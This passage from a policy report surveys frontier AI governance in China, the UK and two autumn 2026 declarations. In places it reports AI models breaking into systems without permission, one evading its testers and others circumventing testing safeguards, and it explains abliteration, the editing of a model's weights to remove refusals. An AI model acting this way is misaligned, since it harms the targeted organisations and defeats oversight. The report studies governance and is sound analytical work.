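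The reference to the life cycle is the most interesting part for frontier AI, because standards that covered training and internal testing would apply to the period that the registration rules leave out. But Wang gave no date, and the planning agency doesn't control the legislature's timetable. The day after the briefing, the legislature's leaders met to decide which texts to put before that week's session. Xinhua's list of those texts includes bills on water and cross-border corruption and a treaty on AI cooperation, but no AI law.

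A general AI law is therefore still at the first stage, announcement, and these plans show no sign of a separate law for frontier models. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times in March that every country was struggling to balance regulation and protection in this area. Cities and provinces are meanwhile trying out their own laws, which Liaowang, a magazine published by Xinhua, described in October as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety. The Standing Committee approved its 2026 plan in outline on 24 December 2025. If it keeps to that schedule, the 2027 plan will soon show whether the general AI law has moved up to a first reading.

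### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion, possibly endangering human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

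Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the party leadership's thinking, though its essays are not law. The warning fits earlier public statements by senior figures. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

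Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and red lines, but doesn't say where the lines should be, and argues that no country should push a single regulatory template on others. Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would have them cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before moving to more sensitive ones. Joint work on sensitive systems does need some trust first, but if models are already slipping out of human control, this approach may delay work on the main problem.

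At a briefing on 3 November, Wang said China wants countries to develop safety standards together and to coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses, according to Sina Finance. In support, Wang cited a recent case in which a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international security incident. This was probably the Hugging Face break-in, because the company had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the attack after finding more restricted American models less useful.

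### An action plan and a new organisation

China made two proposals at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, one of which was a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the points concern development: infrastructure, data, open-source cooperation, energy use, and help for poorer countries. The tenth, the main one on safety, calls for risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, different treatment for different levels of risk, and sharing of information about threats. These ideas overlap with testing and incident reporting, but the plan sets no deadlines and makes nobody responsible for carrying them out.

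The other proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has progressed much further. Its founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its seat is in Shanghai.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes the organisation |
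| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the founding agreement |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more sign, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania |
| 6 November 2026 | China's legislature approves ratification |
| 9 November 2026 | China counts 38 founding members |

CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the first signatories included Kazakhstan and Laos. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports that Russia was also among them. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

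The organisation's broad stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the Chinese government's summary, and widening access to AI technologies and services, which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) puts near the top of its list. Guo said the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South and on building skills and capacity there. That makes it look more like a development agency than an inspectorate. It could give a Laotian ministry cheap computing power and trained staff without anyone examining a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

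The emphasis on access responds to a real imbalance. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Countries with little of the industry also have little say over its rules. China presents the UN as the remedy, as its ambassador did at the Security Council in September, and describes its own organisation as a complement. But Qing Yuan admits that the UN has struggled to coordinate the many forums on AI, and it is not clear that adding another in Shanghai would make this easier.

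### What China has signed

| Text or body | China's position |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Proposed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Not among the backers |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Not signed |
| International network of safety institutes, 2024 | Not a member |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Signed |
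| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, 2026 | Proposed, signed and ratified |

China tends to join texts that have very wide support and ask little of any one country. But its absence from an agreement doesn't always mean it refused to join. The Council of Europe opened its convention only to its members, the EU and the countries that helped negotiate it. China was not one of them, so it can't join until the treaty is in force and it receives an invitation. The network of safety institutes began as a group of partners of the United States. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the clearest example of a text that China could have backed but didn't, though it is hard to tell whether China objected to the planned risk thresholds, the other signatories or something else.

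### Concern about safety, or a bid for influence?

Tanner and colleagues describe China's ambition as building "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". A good deal of evidence supports this. China will host the new organisation, chose its priorities and invited its members. It is also developing technical standards, which can spread a country's methods without a treaty. For example, a country that buys a Chinese traffic system built to a Chinese-led standard will find it easier to buy the next one from China too. Officials told a press conference on 24 November that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). It had also worked with other countries on a guideline about generative AI, covering risks such as deepfakes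 and the "poisoning" of models with bad data.

Chinese commentators also use safety to criticise American and European approaches to AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed the American preference for markets over safety, and criticised the EU for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. About three weeks later, a Chinese model evaded its British testers. When Anthropic called for a slowdown, the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic. Two months later, *Qiushi* published a warning similar to Anthropic's.

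The case that China's concern is sincere rests mostly on what officials wrote for domestic readers. The first Safety Governance Framework described AI seeking power for itself in 2024, nearly two years before the incidents that drew wide attention to the subject, when raising it brought little diplomatic advantage. A minister of state security who worries about foreign models breaking into Chinese infrastructure is acting on China's own interests, which are usually a more reliable motive than concern for humanity. The party also has an obvious reason to dislike any system that escapes its control.

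Both readings are probably right, since a government can fear a technology and still want to write the rules for it. A government interested only in influence would keep proposing organisations and standards that place no burden on its own companies, which describes most of what China has done internationally so far. A government that was also frightened would accept burdens at home. China has made its developers wait for permission when the danger is political speech, but not yet because a model is too capable in biology.

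## The United Kingdom: a testing institute, company pledges and the question of a law

The United Kingdom's system is nearly the reverse of China's. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for severe dangers, often before release, but has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the largest developers, but its government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

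### The promised law

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, made a weaker commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, and the government listed no AI bill among those it planned to introduce. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would follow within a year. According to the campaign group ControlAI, the government also promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one.

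| Date | Position on a bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Delayed until at least the summer | Ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared deterring AI companies |
| June 2025 | Delayed by at least another year | Ministers wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright |
| Autumn 2026 | No bill "for the sake of doing a bill" | The AI minister argued that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain anyway |
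| December 2026 | International agreement first | Ministers want common standards through the G20 |

The Guardian reported the reasons for the 2025 delays at the time. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the third reason himself, as Breese (2026) recounts in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but is not forbidden to train it.

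A bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that it concerns models someone might build in Britain, while most of the advanced models people in Britain use come from American and Chinese companies. Copyright law is little help with those models. When Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the UK.

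In September, Narayan (2026) was less dismissive in writing, telling the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives the government power to make some rules on AI safety without a new act. As Rough explains, the power mainly concerns harms from illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by mid-October.

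Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives the latest position, which is that dedicated legislation will come after an international deal. In 2025 ministers did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration, and now they are waiting for an agreement that administration says it opposes. Unless the US position changes, the wait could last as long as Trump's presidency. After more than two years, the manifesto pledge is still at the first stage of implementation, announcement.

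### How the institute gets access to models

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The EU's AI Office, which unlike the British institute has legal powers and can fine developers, had just over 40 people in its safety unit this summer. Britain appears to have more testers, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job.

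The latest Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not give the institute's share.

The institute needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. Its staff look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the model's safeguards. They then send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

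The institute has published some test results, but too late for outsiders to object to a release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after Anthropic released it, and their tests of OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after its release. No statute entitles the institute to publish over a company's objection. It also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a company that dislikes the results can withhold its next model from testing.

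If a company refuses access, the institute can ask again or tell ministers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does. The institute can download open-weight models once they are released, but by then people who might misuse them can download them too.

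In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan claimed that the institute helps developers find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used". This kind of work has changed a safeguard in at least one documented case. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and that some had led to engineering fixes. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not show that the institute delayed or prevented a release.

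The same year, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model, TIME reported. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, which is hard to refute because the commitments' wording on outside testing is so loose. Releasing the model first also broke no law, so the institute has little to rely on when a developer does not give it early access.

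### Would a statute help?

The committee found ten gaps in British oversight. Most of them correspond to one of the five oversight duties:

| Duty | What applies in Britain now | What the committee found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Companies' voluntary promises | Not among the ten gaps |
| Testing before release | Companies' own tests | Evidence of safety before release; adequate controls on training and internal use |
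| Outside evaluation | Voluntary access for the institute | A legal power to obtain access; independent checks of companies' safety claims |
| Reporting serious incidents | Voluntary disclosure | A duty to report |
| Stopping at agreed risk limits | Limits that companies set for themselves | Agreed thresholds; a power to restrict or halt a model |

The remaining gaps concern open-weight releases, compensation for people whom AI harms, and protection for whistleblowers.

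The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would fill a small part of the gap on incidents. It would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. The company that built the agent would not have to report anything merely because it built the agent, even though it might know far more about what happened.

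The best argument for leaving things as they are is that companies share more with testers who can't punish them. An engineer may show a visiting scientist an odd result from a half-trained model, but would probably consult a lawyer before showing it to a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

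That argument is about who should hold the powers, though, and the Tony Blair Institute itself favours a narrow bill on frontier AI. Parliament could let a separate regulator require access to models and leave the evaluations to the testing institute's scientists. Companies might still become more guarded, knowing that the findings could reach the regulator, but the testing institute would no longer depend on their goodwill to see a model.

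Ministers can also argue that a statute would go out of date quickly. To avoid this, the Tony Blair Institute proposes letting a competent authority set technical details, such as thresholds and report formats, instead of fixing them in the act. This would make the law easier to update, although Parliament would have less say over the details that matter most.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain but has little hold over a laboratory in California that is still training one. A company could also respond to strict British rules by delaying its launches in Britain, and this threat would be more credible than the same threat to the EU, which is a larger market. These problems are a decent reason to want an international agreement, but less of a reason to put off a British law until there is one, because a duty to report incidents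 or give testers access would cost a company much less than losing its British customers.

The case for a statute has strengthened in 2026, partly because of the government's own evidence. The institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the institute is right, companies will increasingly have to decide whether to release models that nobody can show to be safe. The committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts.

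Other critics want to go further. ControlAI would make the institute the regulator, with enforcement powers. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new law and an oversight body that can enforce rules across the whole AI supply chain. A law that broad would cover many harms unrelated to frontier models, such as discrimination by automated systems, and would take longer to write than a short act giving testers a right of access.

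### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which convenes private discussions on international affairs, ran further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. Newspapers called them the King's "Machina Carta". The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains.

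It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. Thesis9 says that leading AI companies signed them, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names no signatories. It lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who helped develop the principles. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said the company welcomed the principles, which is not the same as agreeing to be judged by them.

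Ditchley says its aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system, and its summary of the principles is consistent with that. The themes include AI that serves people and the environment, opportunities in work and education, a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and "prudence at the frontier". The last is the most relevant to frontier AI, but it is so broad that a company could claim to meet it whether it had tested a model for six days or six months.

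The principle of human accountability comes closest to being something an outsider could check. As The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports it, humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. A journalist could ask a company who approved a particular release and whether that person had the authority to stop it, though the company could decline to answer. Ditchley's summary mentions no deadline, capability threshold or procedure for checking compliance, so the principles add little to what most of these companies had already promised at Seoul.

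### A global agreement through the G20

Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, wants Britain to broker a global agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027. In September he argued that governments must take the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the planned agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and proposed four guardrails:

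1. People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They could then watch training and internal use, which would give them a much better view than the institute has now. The first guardrail could include stopping at a risk limit, but Burnham has not proposed one. The second and third cover incident reporting and outside evaluation.

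The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. If the standards define what counts as an incident and specify how much access an evaluator needs, governments will have a specific proposal to accept or reject. Britain is asking other countries to accept checks that its own law does not require, but it could adopt such standards at home without waiting for other governments.

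Unlike most groups that have discussed frontier AI, the G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage but also makes agreement difficult. The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Burnham explained the fourth guardrail as concentrating models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with releasing open-weight models. China is likely to object to this guardrail in particular, because it has defended open models at the UN.

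The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report of 4 December, also lists internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If Britain settles for such a coalition without the United States or China, the compact will leave out the governments with the most power over frontier developers. Even if both joined, a G20 declaration would not create legal duties. The Commons committee wants a convention on AI safety instead, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027.

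The plan may also explain why Britain was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control on 21 September. The government does not appear to have given a public reason, but a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". A government in that role has some reason not to sign one side's text before negotiations begin.

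## The two declarations of autumn 2026: the Call for Control and the Paris Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on the same subject. On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the Call for Control, national leaders tell companies, governments and the UN what they ought to do, whereas the Paris Call contains promises that governments and companies make about their own actions.

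### Why Norway and Finland acted

The Call for Control followed a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The leaders named neither company, but described AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities" and gaining access to real-world systems without permission.

Warnings from inside the companies mattered too. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that Støre was in close contact with other leaders about AI. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

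The comparison with arms companies is a good one, but it supports a stronger measure than his appeal to companies, which creates no new law. Governments can intervene with arms companies because they license what those companies make and export. Few governments have a comparable law for frontier AI.

### The three requests

| Who should act | What the leaders call for | How strong the request is |
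|---|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified independent people with enough access to assess the risks | Demanding, but only a government can make testing mandatory |
| Governments and regional organisations | Develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation | "Ensure" is a strong verb, but there is no deadline |
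| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution | A few meetings would count as exploring |

The leaders use weaker wording for the more ambitious ideas. They want testing, already a familiar practice, to be mandatory, but ask states only to explore an international institution for frontier AI, which would be new. Stubb went a little further in the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he encouraged UN members to act to create such institutions.

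The Call asks companies to test their models, but a company can't oblige its competitors to do the same. The signatories, or at least their parliaments, can make testing mandatory, but none of the signatories promised to propose a law.

The request about expertise and trusted evaluation has received less attention, but it matters to most of the signatories. Kenya or Moldova could pass a law requiring tests but would have hardly anyone qualified to judge the results. If several countries accepted the same standards, a small government could rely on a test that Singapore or the EU had already checked. Developers would also have less reason to skip small markets, since they wouldn't have to repeat the tests for each one.

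### Who signed, and when

At the launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Besides the two organisers, they included Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The full list from the President of the Republic of Finland also includes signatories from Africa, Central Asia and the Gulf. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

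A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. A country may have joined overnight, or the higher number may count Finland twice, since removing the Commission's president from the 22 names leaves 21.

As of 22 September, by the same account, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. France's absence surprised people at home, where Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put it in the headline. The absence was also awkward because France was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI. The declaration that Macron's guests signed in November lists the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it, so by then the French government was at least treating the Call as useful.

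None of the most advanced AI developers is based in the original 20 countries. Canada has Cohere, and the UAE has G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but the leading American and Chinese companies are under the jurisdiction of governments that did not sign. The signatories can influence those companies mainly by setting conditions for selling in their markets, as the EU has done.

### Do the signatories require testing at home?

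The leaders of the Call's original signatories want companies to test their most capable models before release. One way to judge the Call is to check whether each signatory already requires this by law.

| Group | Countries | Legal duty to test frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |
| EEA states outside the EU | Iceland, Norway | Not yet; both await the AI Act |
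| Others | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Apparently not |

The count is therefore eight of 20, or 40%. It would rise to ten once the AI Act applies in Norway and Iceland, which follow most of the EU's single-market rules as members of the European Economic Area (EEA). The European Commission, the remaining signatory, proposed the Act and enforces it for the largest models.

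The eight countries that require testing of frontier models all do so under the same EU law. No signatory appears to have adopted such a requirement on its own. Norway, which led the Call, is among the signatories with no testing requirement.

The "no" for the last group is less certain than the "yes" for the EU members, because a government can sometimes impose tests through licences, procurement or rules for particular industries. But the better-known cases support the "no". Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. In December 2025, Australia decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails it had been considering. Singapore has focused on voluntary testing tools. Kazakhstan's general AI law, passed in November 2025, does not seem to include a testing duty aimed at frontier models. Moldova, an EU candidate, would have to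 adopt the AI Act before joining.

The count falls from eight to zero when measured against the leaders' full request, which was for independent evaluation as well as testing. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, but it doesn't oblige a developer to bring in independent evaluators before release. Only the voluntary code of practice does that, with exceptions.

The leaders didn't say they would legislate, and eleven weeks is too short to pass a law, so the count is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of a broken promise. If it is still eight in two years, not counting countries that inherit the AI Act, the Call will have had little effect on its signatories.

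Some of these governments could act without a law. The Technology Innovation Institute, for example, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the UAE. The institute promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and apparently still hasn't. The UAE's foreign minister has now signed a statement asking companies for transparent safety protocols, and the institute would be an obvious place to start.

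Having a testing law doesn't predict support for the Call, either. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks, and China tests chatbots before public release, though mostly for content. Neither country was an original signatory.

### The proposed international institution

The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not explain how these three functions would work together.

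Suppose governments agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can take over the control systems of a power grid without human help. In March, a developer in California tests its newest model and finds that it can. The institution's standards would have to specify the test. Verification would mean that somebody outside the company learns the result, because either the company has to report it or an inspector was there. The institution would then call states together.

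The Call leaves open what the delegates could decide when they met and whether the developer would have to stop work in the meantime. If the meeting took three weeks to arrange and the developer could carry on, the model might be on sale before the delegates arrived.

The idea also depends on thresholds that do not exist. Nine of the 20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the UAE) had backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in 2024, which led to no agreed thresholds. The institution couldn't convene anyone under this rule until governments agreed on them.

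Supporters of such a body often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which develops international safety standards and sends evaluation and inspection missions. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, makes the case in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, which predates the Paris Call. CeSIA concedes that data centres differ from nuclear sites but thinks part of the IAEA's system could apply to AI. An "IAEA for AI" could set common red lines and check that countries respected them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea in 2023.

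The comparison with nuclear inspection is helpful partly because of its limits. Nuclear inspectors measure physical material that is hard to make and fairly hard to hide, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The closest thing to uranium in AI is probably the hardware, since training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count chips or monitor a data centre, but they would learn much less from this about what a finished model can do, or whether staff are using it inside the company.

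The IAEA also has limited independent authority. Its safety standards are mostly advisory, and it inspects states under agreements they have accepted. An AI agency would need the same consent from the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, and from China, which favours a UN role but has shown little interest in letting outsiders test Chinese models.

Even with the great powers' support, this would take time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. If the leaders behind the Call are right that AI could advance faster than people's ability to manage it, three and a half years is a long time. That may be why the Call also asks states to build on existing mechanisms. It doesn't name any, and countries may disagree about which ones count. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Call after joining the new AI organisation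 that China is setting up in Shanghai.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call's preamble lists three areas of consensus: a clear and predictable regulatory framework, quick results on transparency and risk management, and rigorous standards for evaluation. Its signatories then make three strategic commitments.

**A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** Policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a shared framework, with common technical standards and testing methods that keep pace with the models. It should focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control. The signatories say the international network of testing institutes could help make results easier to compare. They also agree to publish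 non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results.

This is the most useful part of the text. At present, one company might report that its model completed seven of ten hacking exercises and another that its model offers "moderate" help to attackers, so nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. A standard format could require both to state the exercises, the number of attempts and the tools available. But the signatories set no date for the repository and named nobody to run it, and each can decide which of its findings are too sensitive to publish.

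**Responsibility and accountability.** The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This applies throughout a model's life, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Developers and governments then take on separate tasks:

- Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where appropriate.
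- Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, and the importance of dealing with it without losing the benefits of open-weight models.
- Developers recognise the need for continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new abilities, internal red-teaming and protected reporting lines for their researchers. They commit to working on clear governance, with adequate resources and independent oversight.
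- Policymakers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The promise of strict compliance has force only where a national authority has set a standard, though it sounds like the toughest sentence in the declaration. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, developers already have to obey the AI Act, so the promise adds little. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft endorsed oversight by public authorities across a model's whole life, including the training stage that most laws hardly reach. They will find it harder to argue later that governments should have no role at that stage.

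The promise of shutdown mechanisms is easier to check, because a company either can stop a training run quickly or it can't. But the declaration mentions restrictions, pauses and shutdowns without giving any condition that would trigger one. The words "within their control" also create a large exception for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy of a model Mistral has published can keep running it whatever Mistral does.

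The passage about removing safeguards refers to a technique called abliteration. Someone with a copy of a model compares its internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, finds the pattern linked to refusing, and edits the weights to erase it. The edited model is otherwise much the same but rarely refuses. Developers who release open weights don't yet have a dependable defence against this, which may explain why they only "acknowledge" the risk here.

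**Information sharing, reporting and early warning.** The signatories commit to sharing information and describe rapid alert systems as essential. They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely news of serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of serious harm. Companies could share this news with governments or each other, and governments could share it among themselves. Policymakers also commit to giving whistleblowers secure, confidential channels they can use without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

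The heading is firmer than the text beneath it, in which the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. No developer promises to report a specific kind of incident to a specific authority by a deadline. The whistleblower promise is better because anyone can check it by asking each government where its channel is. The three EU members among the signatories can point to the one the EU's AI Office has had since November 2025.

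The official copies of the Paris Call differ by one word. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian Prime Minister's copy leaves it out. Canada posted its text about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the three commitments sets up a method of verification.

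### Six governments or nine?

On the day of the meeting, Canada listed six signatory governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The list on Government.nl, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but has nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. Canada described its list as still being updated, which probably accounts for the added governments but does not explain Sakana AI's absence.

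Of the first six governments to sign the Paris Call, all but France had already signed the Call for Control. Using the longer list of Paris signatories, 24 countries had signed at least one declaration by 10 November, but only five had signed both. Germany, Spain and the European Commission signed the Call for Control in September but are on neither Paris list. The Commission is the most surprising absence, since it has more legal power over frontier developers than any government that signed.

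Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are the largest of the ten companies that signed. Mistral AI and Cohere develop general-purpose models, and Hugging Face hosts other people's. The others on the Canadian list are Sakana AI; Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators; Synthesia, which makes video avatars; and Domyn, an Italian firm that builds models for regulated industries. Much of the declaration has little to do with Synthesia's business, so the number of signatures overstates how much of the frontier the declaration covers.

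Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. His presence shows that Washington was willing to discuss the subject, but perhaps no more than that.

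The US belongs to the network of testing institutes that the Paris signatories want to use, so its testers could still help write a common method without their government endorsing the declaration.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc reported CeSIA's criticism that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, which CeSIA has long wanted. CeSIA had argued earlier that companies tend to abandon, get around or ignore voluntary principles. It is one of the groups behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that keeping control of it would become increasingly difficult. That campaign began in September 2025 and gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines, but with less than a month left, they have agreed on none.

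A company that broke every promise in the Paris Call would face no penalty, and two signatories could set completely different limits and both comply. In one respect, the Paris Call is weaker than the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both. In Seoul, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The Paris Call contains no equivalent promise, though it cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and doesn't cancel them.

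| Duty | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
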